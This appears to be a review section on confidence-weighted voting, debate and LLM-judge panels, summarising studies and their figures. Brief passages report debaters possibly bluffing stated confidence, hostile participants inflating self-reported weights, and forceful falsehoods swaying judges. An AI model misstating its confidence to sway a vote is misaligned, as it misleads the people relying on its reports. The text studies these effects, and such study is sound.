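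An easy way to get several votes is to sample several answers from one model and take the most common one. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this method as *self-consistency* in 2022. Because all the answers come from the same model, its average accuracy gives no reason to prefer one answer to another. Ai and colleagues prove that a majority vote is the best rule for equally accurate voters, and they apply this to repeated sampling. But their proof covers only voting rules that use the answers alone. If the model is more confident in some answers than in others, its confidence scores may add useful information.

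Confidence scores can change the result of a majority vote only if they differ between answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers an arithmetic problem five times. It answers "12" three times, with a confidence of 0.60 each time, and "15" twice, with a confidence of 0.95 each time. The weighted totals are 1.80 for "12" and 1.90 for "15", so "15" wins. It would still win if every score were halved, so overconfidence that inflates every score by the same factor has no effect. If all five answers had a confidence of 0.95, "12" would win, as in an ordinary majority vote, even if 0.95 were perfectly calibrated for questions of that kind.

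A weighted vote among one model's answers therefore depends on whether right answers get higher confidence scores than wrong answers *to the same question*. Neither ECE nor the usual AUROC measures this. Most of the pairs in AUROC compare answers to different questions, so a model can have a high AUROC just by being more confident on easy questions than on hard ones.

The gaps between scores matter as well as their order. In the example, raising the confidence in "12" from 0.60 to 0.70 would leave the order unchanged, but "12" would win by 2.10 to 1.90. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) handles this with confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC), which rescales the scores within each question before adding them up. An adjustable setting controls the rescaling. At one extreme, all the weights are equal, which gives a majority vote, and at the other, the single most confident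 answer wins.

The paper uses the example of a model that is right 60% of the time to show how weighting could reduce the number of samples needed. A majority vote needs about 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy, but a vote that counts right answers double needs fewer than 10. In tests on nine models and four datasets, CISC matched self-consistency with over 40% fewer samples on average. The best-calibrated confidence signal was the least useful for the vote, which is consistent with the point about ranking answers within a question.

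The illustration is more optimistic than the tests because it assumes a 60% chance of success on every question, whereas real models do better on some questions than on others. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, where it gives the same wrong answer the other 70% of the time. Its average accuracy is 60%, but a vote with unlimited samples is right on only 50% of the questions. Giving right answers double weight would not change the outcome on the hard half, because 2 × 0.30 is still less than 0.70. It would produce the right outcome on questions where the right answer appears more than a third of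 the time.

*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), by Yichao Fu and colleagues, uses token probabilities instead of stated confidence. The method, DeepConf, discards the attempts in which the model's reasoning looks least certain and weights the rest. With 512 attempts per question, it raised the accuracy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 97.0% with majority voting to 99.9%. The competition has only 30 questions, so the gain is less than one question. The saving in computation is more useful. A version that stops unpromising attempts early generated up to 84.7% fewer tokens.

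A system can also get the scores from a separate request. In *VecCISC* (2026), a follow-up to CISC, a model acting as a reviewer reads the question, the options, one answer and the reasoning behind it, and rates from 0 to 1 how likely the answer is to be correct. The extra requests use some of the computation that weighting is supposed to save.

### Two tests against a majority vote

Zhang and colleagues compared stated and token-probability confidence in 30 open models, then ran a small voting test on GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. They sampled 16 answers to each question in eight classification tasks. One prompt asked only for an answer, another also asked for one of three confidence phrases (weighted 3, 2 and 1), and another asked for a score from 0 to 10.

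| Vote | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority, no confidence requested | 73.1% |
| Weighted by three phrases | 75.3% |
| Weighted by a score from 0 to 10 | 78.3% |

A gain of five points is large, and the finer scale gave the larger gain, as one would expect if wrong answers often get slightly lower scores. But the three votes count different sets of answers, so some of the gain could come from the prompt, if asking for confidence makes the model answer better. Counting the same 16 answers with and without weights would have isolated the effect of the weights. The prompt is a less likely explanation because leaving out the request for confidence did not change accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, although that experiment used other models. They call the voting test illustrative.

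Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, counted the same answers both ways. They further trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 using several methods, and their voting comparison includes three of them. GRPO rewards only correct answers, while RLCR and RLCM also reward better confidence scores. The figures are averages over several benchmarks.

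| Training method | Source of the confidence score | Single answer | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Change from weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCM | Probe of the model's activations | 0.627 | 0.733 | 0.748 | +0.015 |
| GRPO | Probe of the model's activations | 0.629 | 0.719 | 0.723 | +0.004 |
| RLCR | Number written by the model | 0.589 | 0.683 | 0.675 | −0.008 |

Voting itself improved accuracy by 9 to 11 points, and confidence weighting changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Weighting made the vote slightly worse for RLCR, the only method that used stated confidence. Wang and colleagues attribute RLCM's larger gain to better-calibrated confidence, but a vote among one model's answers depends on how well confidence ranks answers to the same question, which they did not report separately. The comparison also changes both the training method and the source of the score. RLCR's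 written numbers took few distinct values, so they may have been too coarse to separate answers to the same question, regardless of how training affected calibration. Changes as small as 0.004 and 0.008 may also be noise.

Weighting votes by stated confidence led to a gain of 5 points in one test and a loss of 0.8 in the other. An operator can check which result applies with almost no extra work, because the same labelled answers can be used to test both kinds of vote.

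### Models that use different scales

When the voters are different models, one model's inflated scores no longer cancel out. A model that doubles all its scores has twice the influence on every question.

In *MARGIN*, Armstrong (2026) measured how comparable stated confidence is across 18 models on three sets of programming tasks. Among pairs of answers to the same task in which exactly one program was correct, Armstrong checked how often the correct program came from the more confident model, counting ties as half. Choosing at random would score 50%.

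| Programming tasks | Correct program had the higher stated confidence |
|---|---|
| HumanEval | 46.5% |
| MBPP | 49.9% |
| BigCodeBench (hard subset) | 42.4% |

On BigCodeBench, models with higher average confidence tended to pass fewer tests, with a correlation of −0.69 between the two averages, so an operator would have done better to choose the less confident model. Confidence could still be informative within a single model, since each model could be a little more confident when it was right, even if the weaker models gave higher numbers throughout.

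The result depends partly on which models are in the pool. Among the nine cloud-hosted models, the figure for BigCodeBench was 45.7%, with a margin of error that includes 50%. Even in this group, there was no sign that raw confidence helps in choosing between models.

### Correlated errors

Log-odds weights would be unsafe even if every voter were perfectly calibrated, because their derivation also requires voters' mistakes to be independent. Suppose voter A is right 80% of the time, three other voters are each right 65% of the time, and all four report these rates as their confidence. The three are copies of one model and always give the same answer, so the rule counts one opinion three times. Each copy has a weight of 0.62, and together they outweigh A by 1.86 to 1.39. The group is therefore right 65% of the time, although A alone would be right 80% of the time.

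Different models share many mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote missed a right answer that some model had given on about 14% of the questions. The paper concludes that no method of combining the answers without labels could recover those right answers. The evidence doesn't support a claim that broad, because the comparison covers only a majority vote.

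*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more mistakes when they come from the same developer or have the same base architecture. Accurate models also share more mistakes with one another than weaker models do. This makes it hard to assemble a good panel, since the most accurate models are also the least independent. The study measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, so agreement on right answers does not explain the result.

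Correlation between votes quickly reduces the benefit of adding voters. If any two of *N* voters' votes have a correlation of *ρ*, a standard formula shows that their vote share varies as much as that of *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent voters. For 15 voters with a correlation of 0.3, that is about 2.9 independent voters. Adding more voters at the same correlation could raise this only to about 3.3.

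*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the error that remains however many models vote. It treats each model's mistakes as the result of a shared difficulty and an individual one, with *ρ* as the shared part. If every model has accuracy *α*, the error rate of the majority approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *α*)/√*ρ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are right 80% of the time with *ρ* = 0.5, this is about 12%. Independent models of the same accuracy could push the error rate as close to zero as the operator liked, and with *ρ* = 1 it would stay at 20%, the error rate of a single model.

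### When a confident majority is wrong

Shared mistakes would matter less if models were unsure about them, since a few confident dissenters could then win a weighted vote. But research on people suggests that those who share a mistake are often more confident than those who dissent. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), Asher Koriat paired people who had answered the same questions separately and took the answer of the more confident person in each pair. This method was more accurate than the better member of the pair on questions that most people got right, but less accurate on questions that most people got wrong. Koriat's explanation is that people are more confident in answers that others widely share, which are usually but not always right.

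Something similar may be true of models. Yax and colleagues found that a model's confidence can track the consistency of its answers instead of their accuracy. If several models have learned the same misconception, weighting their votes by confidence will increase that misconception's lead.

*A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (2017), by Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, includes the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes because Philadelphia is a large, famous city, while those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no. Both groups are about equally confident, so weighting their votes by confidence does not help.

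Their remedy is to also ask people how they think others will answer, then choose the *surprisingly popular* answer, meaning the one that gets more votes than the group predicted. People who know about Harrisburg expect most others to get it wrong, whereas people who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them, so "no" is more popular than predicted. Across all 490 questions in their experiments, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the questions for which people also stated their confidence, it made about 36% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. Confidence weighting therefore made fewer errors than a majority vote on those questions, but more than the surprisingly popular method.

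Ai and colleagues argue that the surprisingly popular method suits language models less well and should do worse than a majority vote. In their simulation of two-option questions with four voters whose accuracies were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the method was right 79.9% of the time and the majority vote 85.1%. But the simulated voters make independent mistakes, so the simulation leaves out the shared misconceptions that the method was designed to correct. The results on Colombian law suggest that such misconceptions are common among models too.

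### Weights from measured accuracy

Instead of asking models how reliable they are, we can measure their reliability. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* that weights based on self-reported confidence let a hostile participant set its own influence. Measured weights also correct for overconfidence in participants that aren't hostile, but they require collecting labels.

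Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapted a method that Roger Cooke developed for panels of human experts. Each model states a probability for every option. A model's weight in a subject is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the right answers on that subject's labelled *seed questions*. The system then averages the models' stated probabilities using these weights and picks the option with the highest result.

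Because of the logarithm, confident mistakes sharply reduce a voter's weight. In the earlier three-voter example, A gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 on 60% of the questions and 0.05 on the rest, for a geometric mean of 0.29. B and C each have 0.54. After scaling, A has 21% of the total weight and B and C have 39% each. When A disagrees with the other two, its option gets an average probability of 0.44 and loses, so the group has the accuracy of a majority vote, 74.2%. If all three weights were equal, as in a plain average of stated probabilities, A's option would get (0.95 + 0.30 + 0.30)/3, or 0.52, and A, the overconfident voter, would again overrule B and C.

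Zheng and Zhang compared these methods on MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro. They tested a panel of three strong models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.4) and a larger panel that added four models of varying quality.

| Accuracy (%) | Majority vote | Plain average of stated probabilities | Cooke weighting | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, three models | 94.2 | 93.9 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
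| MMLU-Pro, three models | 87.0 | 86.0 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| MMLU, seven models | 92.3 | 92.1 | 94.3 | 93.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, seven models | 84.2 | 83.8 | 87.8 | 88.0 |

The plain average, which uses the models' own probabilities without adjustment, did slightly worse than a majority vote in all four tests. Cooke weighting did clearly better than both with the mixed panel, but it used labels for a fifth of the questions. An operator with those labels could also have identified the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which alone did about as well on MMLU-Pro as the weighted panel of seven.

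Zheng and Zhang also found that Cooke weighting beat weights based on seed accuracy alone, by 87.8% to 85.3% on MMLU-Pro with seven models. This is weaker evidence for scoring probabilities than it appears. Their accuracy weights seem to use the same exponential formula, which turns accuracies of 88% and 74% into weights that differ by only about 15%. The comparison does not include log-odds weights, which would differ more.

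Measured weights helped most when some voters were confidently wrong. In one test, the researchers combined the three strong models with five artificial voters that gave confident wrong answers in economics. On economics questions, the accuracy of the plain average fell to 67.4% and that of the majority vote to 71.6%, while Cooke weighting reached 88.9%. With the seven-model panel on MMLU-Pro, accuracy was 85.9% with five seed questions per subject and 87.4% with fifty.

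Ai and colleagues tried to get the benefit of log-odds weights without labels by estimating each model's accuracy from how often it agreed with the others, then applying the formula for *K* options. In the simulation with four voters, where the accuracies were known exactly, the optimal weights gave 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.1% for a majority vote and 90.3% for the best voter. The gains were smaller with real models and estimated accuracies.

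| Accuracy (%), four models | Majority vote | Estimated optimal weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (which of two replies is better) | 72.2 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| MMLU | 89.3 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| ARMMAN (who will drop out of a maternal health programme) | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.3 |

Gains of 0.5 to 1.5 points are worth having when they need no labels and almost no computation. But agreement is a risky substitute for accuracy when models share mistakes, because agreeing makes them look reliable. On MMLU questions where at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option, the estimated weights raised accuracy from 17.2% to 24.8%, which still left about three quarters of the answers wrong.

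Yao, Dong and colleagues tested a track record built from grades instead of right-or-wrong labels. In *Roundtable Policy* (2025), models grade each participant's past answers, and another model reads the new answers together with these records and writes a combined answer. On a set of science questions, this method scored 13.0% higher than the average single model, compared with 5.0% higher for a majority vote and 3.7% higher for a vote with confidence-based weights. On science proposals, the majority vote scored 2.4% higher and the confidence-weighted vote 2.8% higher, so confidence weighting made little difference on either task. The 13.0% gain can't all be due to the track record, because the model that combines the answers can also write a better one than any it was given. A poor record did harm, since with only one round of past grades the combined answers were worse than those of the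 average single model.

Armstrong keeps the models' stated confidence but corrects it continually from their results. For each model, MARGIN divides the confidence scale into three bands and keeps running averages of accuracy and stated confidence in each, giving recent answers more weight. If a model in the top band has been right 60% of the time with an average confidence of 0.90, MARGIN multiplies its next score in that band by about 0.67, so 0.90 becomes 0.60. When a band has few observations, the correction relies more on the model's overall record. MARGIN then uses the corrected scores as linear weights in the vote.

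| Accuracy of the chosen program (%) | Raw stated confidence | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 94.5 | 95.3 |
| MBPP | 87.9 | 92.3 |
| BigCodeBench (hard subset) | 13.9 | 27.9 |

Only the HumanEval difference is within the margin of error. The raw scores left the leading programs tied on 60% to 79% of the tasks, so these results depend on how the software breaks ties. With random tie-breaking, the gains were 8.8, 10.6 and 12.8 points. Two programs count as the same answer only if their text is nearly identical, so many of these votes probably just chose the program with the highest score. The study did not compare either method with equal votes or with the best single model, so it shows that correcting the confidence scores is better than using the raw scores, but not whether votes should be weighted by confidence at all.

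MARGIN can also adapt when the tasks change. After learning from HumanEval, it had an ECE of 0.13 on BigCodeBench, compared with 0.67 for the raw scores, and it beat five other methods that updated in the same way. When it started on BigCodeBench with no history, four of the five did better than MARGIN.

All these figures assume the system learns whether every model's answer was right, including the answers that lost the vote. This is realistic for programs the operator can test automatically, but many systems check only the answer they use. When Armstrong updated the record only for the model with the highest corrected confidence, ECE on BigCodeBench rose from 0.13 to 0.46, because the other models' records went out of date. Occasionally checking some of the losing answers might prevent this, though Armstrong has not tested it.

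## Confidence in debates and in panels of judges

Suppose two models debate whether sharks can get cancer (they can). Each first answers alone. Model A answers yes with a confidence of 70, and model B answers no with a confidence of 95. Each then reads the other's reasons and answers again. After a fixed number of rounds, the system may take a vote, keep the more confident debater's answer, or ask another model or a panel of judges to decide from the transcript.

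Confidence can affect the result at three points. In a debate, model A may concede because it sees that model B stated a confidence of 95. A judge may side with B because B's argument sounds certain, even if the judge never sees B's stated confidence. On a panel, software may give more weight to the verdicts of confident judges.

### Both sides expect to win

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested how well language models estimate their own chances of winning a debate. Ten models took part in 60 debates on six policy motions. In each debate, both sides gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After every speech, each debater privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. The two sides wrote their speeches at the same time, so each had seen all the earlier speeches but not its opponent's latest one.

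Only one side can win, so the two sides' chances of winning add up to 100%, and the debaters' average confidence should be 50% no matter how unequal the models are. The researchers also had models debate copies of themselves, so that neither side had the stronger debater.

| Debates | Confidence after opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
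| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, told that their chance is 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies, each side sees the other's number | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

The rise in confidence is a separate error from the high starting level. If a debate goes well for one side, that side's confidence should go up and its opponent's should go down, leaving the average unchanged. The average rose in all four kinds of debate, even when the models had been told their chances were equal.

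Prasad and Nguyen are right that both sides can't have a real chance of winning above 75%, but two careful forecasters could both state 75% in a single debate, because neither has read the other's closing speech. The averages are better evidence of overconfidence, since calibrated forecasts would not average above 50%, whatever each debater had read. The prompt might have inflated the numbers by telling the models to think of them as bets in dollars, but models told that their chances were equal opened at 50.0% on average, so they seem to have treated the number as a probability.

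As in a weighted vote, these numbers are a poor guide for a judge because different models overstate their confidence by different amounts. Average opening confidence was 79% for a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters and 67% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and overconfidence was unrelated to a model's size or benchmark results. Recalibration would need a reliable record of who won, which the researchers could not get because their AI jurors disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. Without that record, the study also can't show whether the more confident side tended to argue better.

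Debaters showed little sign of strategic overconfidence. Those who knew that their opponent would see their stated confidence opened at 63.5%, compared with 64.1% when it was private. Prasad and Nguyen suspect some bluffing because public numbers contradicted the debater's private reasoning slightly more often than private ones did (20.4% against 17.6% of the cases where that reasoning included a number), but the difference is too small to be strong evidence.

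Prompting debaters to consider why their opponent could win reduced the rise in their confidence from about 10 points to 3. They still started at 67% confidence and ended at 70%, so the prompt did not fix their initial overconfidence.

### Debates on questions with a right answer

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) measured confidence in debates among copies of one model about whether a source supports a statement. Confidence in the second round correlated at 0.69 with confidence in the first, but at only 0.10 with correctness. Debate slightly improved how well confidence separated correct from incorrect answers, raising the AUROC from 0.535 to 0.606. Even so, answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for those between 0.6 and 0.7.

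Debate can correct confident mistakes. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect. In 577 cases, the first model gave a wrong answer with over 90% confidence, then changed it after the other model responded. But models that changed their answers usually became more confident, and models that kept their answers did not become less confident. The 577 cases don't show that debate helped overall, because that also depends on how many right answers it overturned.

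Small models seem especially likely to follow the group. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran debates among ten copies of a model with 7 to 8 billion parameters, in which each copy saw its peers' answers, reasons and stated confidence. In the worst case, the copies adopted the most common answer 85.5% of the time. Debate was no more accurate than having each copy revise its answer alone, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of showing stated confidence, but showing it did not prevent the copies from following the group.

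### Debate systems that display confidence

The best results for displayed confidence come from ConfMAD, the system in Lin and Hooi's (2025) *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*. Two different models answer separately, then take turns replying for two rounds. Each is shown the other's confidence and prompted to pay special attention to it. The system keeps the more confident model's final answer. Lin and Hooi tested stated confidence and token-probability confidence, both raw and after several kinds of recalibration. Platt scaling, which fits a curve with two adjustable numbers to labelled answers, usually worked best.

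GPT-4o-mini debated either Llama 3.1 70B or Microsoft's Phi-4 on two sets of mathematics problems (BIGGSM and MATH), a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BBH) and MMLU.

| Accuracy (%) | Better model alone | Debate without confidence | Raw stated confidence | Recalibrated stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BIGGSM | 62.8 | 62.1 | 60.8 | 65.5 |
| Llama, BBH | 71.8 | 73.0 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| Llama, MMLU | 82.0 | 78.3 | 82.9 | 83.1 |
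| Llama, MATH | 60.0 | 69.3 | 73.0 | 72.5 |
| Phi-4, BIGGSM | 76.0 | 69.3 | 70.8 | 73.0 |
| Phi-4, BBH | 71.8 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 78.1 |
| Phi-4, MMLU | 78.2 | 80.5 | 82.9 | 83.4 |
| Phi-4, MATH | 73.0 | 75.5 | 78.4 | 78.4 |

Debate with recalibrated confidence beat debate without confidence in all eight cases, by 3.6 points on average. Using raw stated confidence instead gave about two thirds of that gain.

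ConfMAD has one advantage in this comparison that is unrelated to debate, because when two models still disagree at the end, it picks the more confident one, whereas a majority vote has to pick at random. But this accounts for little of the gain, because the individual debaters' final answers also became more accurate, by 3.3 points on average. Confidence apparently helped the models decide when to change their answers. On MMLU, for example, Llama was right 82.0% of the time alone, 76.7% after a debate without confidence and 83.1% after a debate with recalibrated stated confidence.

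Recalibration mattered more for token-probability confidence in the debates between GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 on MMLU. Final accuracy was 80.1% with raw scores, slightly lower than with no scores, and 83.5% with Platt scaling. Lin and Hooi found that when the debaters disagreed after the first exchange and had different scores, the debater with the right answer had the higher score in only 27 of 99 cases using raw scores, compared with 100 of 174 after recalibration.

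These gains may not extend to other tasks and models. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) ran their own version of ConfMAD on pairs of open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Compared with the better model alone, debate with stated confidence scored 4.4 points higher on MMLU but 2.8 to 7.3 points lower on four other tasks, which covered true-or-false questions, hate speech and people's stances on an issue. Debate without stated confidence had almost the same results. The researchers point out that these four tasks are more ambiguous than factual questions. The debates also had only one round.

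Their own method, confidence-gated fusion, limits what a debate can change. A model keeps its original answer unless the debate raises its confidence by more than a threshold learned from labelled questions. The system then combines the two models' confidences. If both give the same answer at 0.80, the combined confidence is

0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94.

This formula treats the models as independent, although they have read each other's arguments. Elahi and colleagues therefore multiply the combined log-odds by a discount, also learned from labelled questions. The median discount was 0.65, which would reduce 0.94 to 0.86. For stated confidence, the discount lowered ECE from 0.112 to 0.063.

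The method scored between 0.9 points below and 3.4 points above the better model alone, so it mostly avoided the losses from debate. It more consistently improved how well the confidence score ranked the final answers. Combining the original answers without a debate worked substantially less well, as did limiting answer changes without combining the scores.

### Training models to use each other's confidence

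Calibrated scores don't help a debate if the models ignore them or respond to them badly. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained two small models to state calibrated confidence and to consider other debaters' confidence when revising their answers. The training rewarded correct answers and well-calibrated scores.

The argument for this starts from a mathematical model of debate by Choi and colleagues. Each debater keeps a tally for every possible answer and adds one for each debater that gives it. Suppose a debater's tallies are 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. If three of five debaters then give the right answer and two give the wrong one, the tallies become 6 and 4, and the belief is still 60%. On average, debate in this model neither helps nor hurts.

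Suppose that debaters add each other's confidence to the tally instead of adding one. If right answers come with a confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones with 0.5, the tally becomes 5.4 to 3.0 and belief in the right answer rises to 64%. Zhu and colleagues prove that debate improves beliefs on average if right answers tend to have higher confidence. If that assumption fails, and wrong answers have 0.8 while right ones have 0.5, the belief falls to 56%.

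In the experiments, five copies of a model debated for five rounds. In some versions, the system also sampled ten answers and started the debate with five chosen to differ as much as possible. With this change, at least one of Qwen's starting answers was right 91% of the time, up from 79%. As a control, the researchers also trained models to choose the best answer without rewarding calibrated confidence. The figures below are averages over six benchmarks.

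| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Varied starting answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Varied answers, trained without confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied answers and trained confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Ordinary debate did worse than a majority vote, while debate with trained confidence beat the vote by one to two and a half points. When the starting answers were varied, the confidence reward added about two points for Qwen and one for Llama over the control. Varying the starting answers added little once the models' confidence had been trained.

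The comparison does not include a majority vote among the trained models, so some of the gain could come from better individual answers instead of better debate. Zhu and colleagues partly address this by starting an ordinary debate and a debate with trained confidence from the same answers, and the trained models corrected more of the initial mistakes. But the models were small and each debated only copies of itself, so the test does not show whether different models could learn to interpret one another's confidence scores.

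### A persuasive falsehood against a plain truth

When a judge decides the debate, confident wording can matter even if no debater states a confidence score. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tested this on TruthfulQA with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. One copy of a model explained the right answer neutrally. Another defended a false answer forcefully, without expressing doubt. A third copy read both in random order, chose an answer and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

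The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of questions on which the judge chooses the false answer. The confidence-weighted override rate is the judge's total confidence on those questions divided by its total confidence on all questions. Suppose a judge chooses the false answer on 3 of 10 questions. If its confidence is 0.9 when it is wrong and 0.6 when it is right, the weighted rate is 2.7/6.9, or 39%. Swapping the two confidences gives 1.8/8.1, or 22%. A weighted rate above the plain rate of 30% means that the judge is, on average, more confident in its mistakes than in its right choices.

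Agarwal and Khanna calculated the judge's confidence by dividing its rating by 5 and multiplying the result by the probability it gave its chosen answer. Most of the models had their lowest weighted rates when the arguments were 90 to 120 words long. With longer arguments, the rate climbed for Mistral 7B, rose slightly for Llama 3.2 and Granite 3.2 8B, and stayed fairly low for Phi-4. Mistral and Granite were about equally confident whether right or wrong. Llama and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model became less confident in wrong choices as the arguments got longer, but Phi-4's self-ratings stayed fairly high. Ignoring low-confidence verdicts would therefore filter out some of Llama's and Qwen's errors but few of Mistral's or Granite's.

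The study shows that judges accept confident falsehoods, but it doesn't show how much the confident style contributes, because the false answer was always written forcefully and the true answer neutrally. Judges might also have believed TruthfulQA's misconceptions regardless of style. A fair test of style would present the same answer in both styles.

### Whether judges mark down hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) includes such a test. The researchers took answers to factual questions and added either confident phrases, such as "I am confident that", or hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", without changing the facts. Each judge also had the correct answer, so it could grade without using the wording as a clue. These are the results for two Llama 3 judges on answers that GPT-4 had written.

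| Answers the judge accepted | Original wording | Confident wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, right answers | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, wrong answers | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, right answers | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, wrong answers | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% |

Hedging made the smaller judge reject about half of the right answers it would otherwise have accepted. The larger judge was much less sensitive, so the problem may be smaller still in current models. Both judges accepted confidently worded answers slightly less often than answers in their original wording. Human judges showed no such bias.

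The small judge may have marked down some answers because their hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", sounded like the start of a refusal. But the effect also appeared when judges compared two models' answers. Adding hedges to the stronger model's answers made the judges switch to the weaker model in over 30% of cases. A debater that honestly expresses doubt can therefore lose to one that is wrong but sounds sure.

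### Token probabilities in a debate

A judge could instead receive a token-probability score for each debater's argument. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues studied whether such scores reflect the quality of the reasoning in *The Confident Liar* (2026). In their debates about grading essays, one copy of GPT-4o-mini argued for a range of marks, and another looked for flaws in that argument. GPT-5-mini then rated how well both debaters followed instructions, justified their claims and cited evidence from the essay.

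| | Debater proposing marks | Debater criticising |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of token score with rated quality | 0.335 | 0.177 |
| AUROC for detecting serious failures | 0.804 | 0.634 |

The token scores were fairly good at detecting serious failures, such as invented evidence and major contradictions, in the first debater's proposal, but much less useful for the critic's response. The critic's average token probability was also about 0.05 lower through the middle of its response, so a judge who compared raw scores would tend to favour the first debater, whoever was right. Keramati and colleagues suggest that criticism can take more directions than support, which makes each word harder to predict.

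These figures are probably too high, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising the token probabilities and reported the strongest correlation for each measure. The quality ratings also come from a single AI judge. The researchers plan to test whether token scores predict the accuracy of the final answer but report no results yet, so the study doesn't show that using the scores would improve a debate's outcome.

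### Panels of model judges

Model judges are often overconfident in their verdicts. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 of them on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers, each with one right answer and one that contains a subtle error. Each judge chose an answer and stated its confidence.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 0.118 |
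| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 0.121 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.180 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.264 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.393 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 0.742 |

The least accurate judges had the largest calibration errors, as expected from the hard-easy effect, so weighting by stated confidence does little to reduce their influence. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy is far below the 50% expected from random guessing. It may tend to choose the subtly wrong answers, or the scoring may count other problems, such as unreadable replies, as errors.

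Tian and colleagues then compared two ways of combining the verdicts of several judges. One was voting. In the other, which they call fusion, another model reads the two answers and all the judges' verdicts, explanations and confidence scores, then makes the final choice.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of the panel | 80.0% |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 80.0% |
| Vote with extra weight for near-certain verdicts | 81.7% |
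| Fusion by Qwen3-235B | 86.3% |
| Fusion by GPT-4o | 49.7% |

Weighting by confidence did not improve accuracy. Giving extra weight to near-certain verdicts got six more pairs right out of 350, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Fusion's results depended heavily on which model made the final choice. Qwen3-235B overruled the majority correctly 34 times and incorrectly 12 times. GPT-4o overruled it correctly 6 times and incorrectly 112 times, and was no more accurate than when it judged alone. An operator would need labelled questions to choose the model, and the best score among 12 candidates on one test probably overstates how well that candidate would do on another.

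The gain from fusion is also weak evidence about the value of confidence scores, because the model was prompted to note the scores but focus on the quality of the explanations, and no version left the scores out. Self-consistency, a simpler method that here took the most common of ten verdicts from DeepSeek-R1 alone, judged 85.4% of pairs correctly, only three pairs fewer than the best fusion.

Judges on a panel also share mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine model judges were worth only about two independent ones. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what nine independent judges would have achieved, even when the researchers used the correct answers to set the weights.

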